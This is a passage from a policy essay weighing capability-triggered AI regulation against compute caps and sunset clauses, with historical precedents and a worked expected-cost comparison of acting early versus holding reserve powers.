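For the fifth principle, Amodei considered capping the computing power that developers may use for research. According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), he prefers a capability trigger, under which an agency would decide how safe a model must be at each level of ability and could stop the training or use of any model that fell short. He argues that this rewards developers for making models safer, while a cap only slows them down. A cap would be easier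 to enforce, though, because inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can measure what a model can do.

OpenAI's leaders published a similar idea the same day, writing that going beyond "successive capability thresholds" should require proof of sufficient safeguards (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Agreement between two leading developers makes such a law more likely to pass, but both companies would also want to influence where the thresholds go.

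Anthropic has begun to apply some of the principles to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait. He calls the company's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and safety work is not good enough by then. This is a scheduled conditional review, but Anthropic decides whether it has met the condition.

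Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. A law that widened or ended an oversight body's powers under certain conditions would have the same defect if it did not say how to test for those conditions.

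Some critics think the November plan is still too weak. Common Dreams reports that safety experts doubt it would prevent the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Casar still wants a ban. The plan also offers little to people who worry that the powers will last too long. Neither Stanton nor Mynavi News mentions any condition that would end those powers.

### Powers that outlast their reasons

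Governments often keep temporary powers beyond their original end date. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two stayed in force until March 2020. But most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended on schedule two years later.

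One likely reason for the difference is that people could see the pandemic receding, but no official could show that terrorism had gone away. AI looks more like terrorism in this respect. An official who let a licensing law lapse would be blamed for the next accident and get little credit for cheaper models. Auditors who made their living from the law would lobby to keep it, and so might large developers if it kept out competitors. Each renewal would also give politicians another chance to demand favours from the companies.

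Winter and Bullock accept that officials with new powers may be too eager to use them, and rely on Congress and the White House to restrain them. This safeguard is less reassuring when the White House is itself in a dispute with a developer, as it was during the June shutdown of Anthropic's models.

In the worked comparison, lasting powers matter most after a false alarm. Suppose warnings come in 80% of severe cases but also in a quarter of cases with no severe risk. If the powers never lapse, each false alarm causes the full loss of 10, and the expected total for reserve capacity rises from 9.2 without false alarms to 11.2. If the powers lapse early enough to limit that loss to 3, the total is 9.8.

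However, a reliable sunset clause also lowers the expected cost of acting now. If a government could recognise after a few years that there was no severe risk, and end the broad powers at half their full cost, acting now would have an expected cost of 8, which is less than that of reserve capacity even without false alarms. So the difficulty of ending regulation is a reason to wait, and people who trust sunset clauses should be more willing to grant strong powers early.

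### Warnings that come too late

Reserve capacity has the opposite problem if the trigger comes after the damage, which could easily happen with an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face or a model that people have already copied. In the comparison, suppose the government responds to warnings so slowly that broad powers limit the harm to 40 instead of 10. Then even if every severe case came with a warning, reserve capacity would only match acting now, with a total of 12.

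If an overseer's powers change when models reach a certain capability, a developer can also delay the change if it depends on the developer's own reports. Thezvi fears that companies could easily game the risk assessments Amodei wants. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its own policy. The overseer would need to run some of the capability tests itself, on unreleased models.

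The trigger can also be more sensitive. Suppose a cautious test gives a warning in only 40% of severe cases but never raises a false alarm. Its expected total is 15.6. A more sensitive test catches 80% of severe cases but raises false alarms in a quarter of the harmless ones. Its expected total is 11.2, even if the powers never lapse. The more sensitive test remains better than acting now as long as it raises false alarms in fewer than 35% of harmless cases.

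Amodei's speed limit would help by lengthening the time between a warning and the next, more capable model. But 60 to 90 days is long enough only for an agency that already has testers, computers and access to the model. An agency that first had to hire staff could easily spend the whole period doing so.
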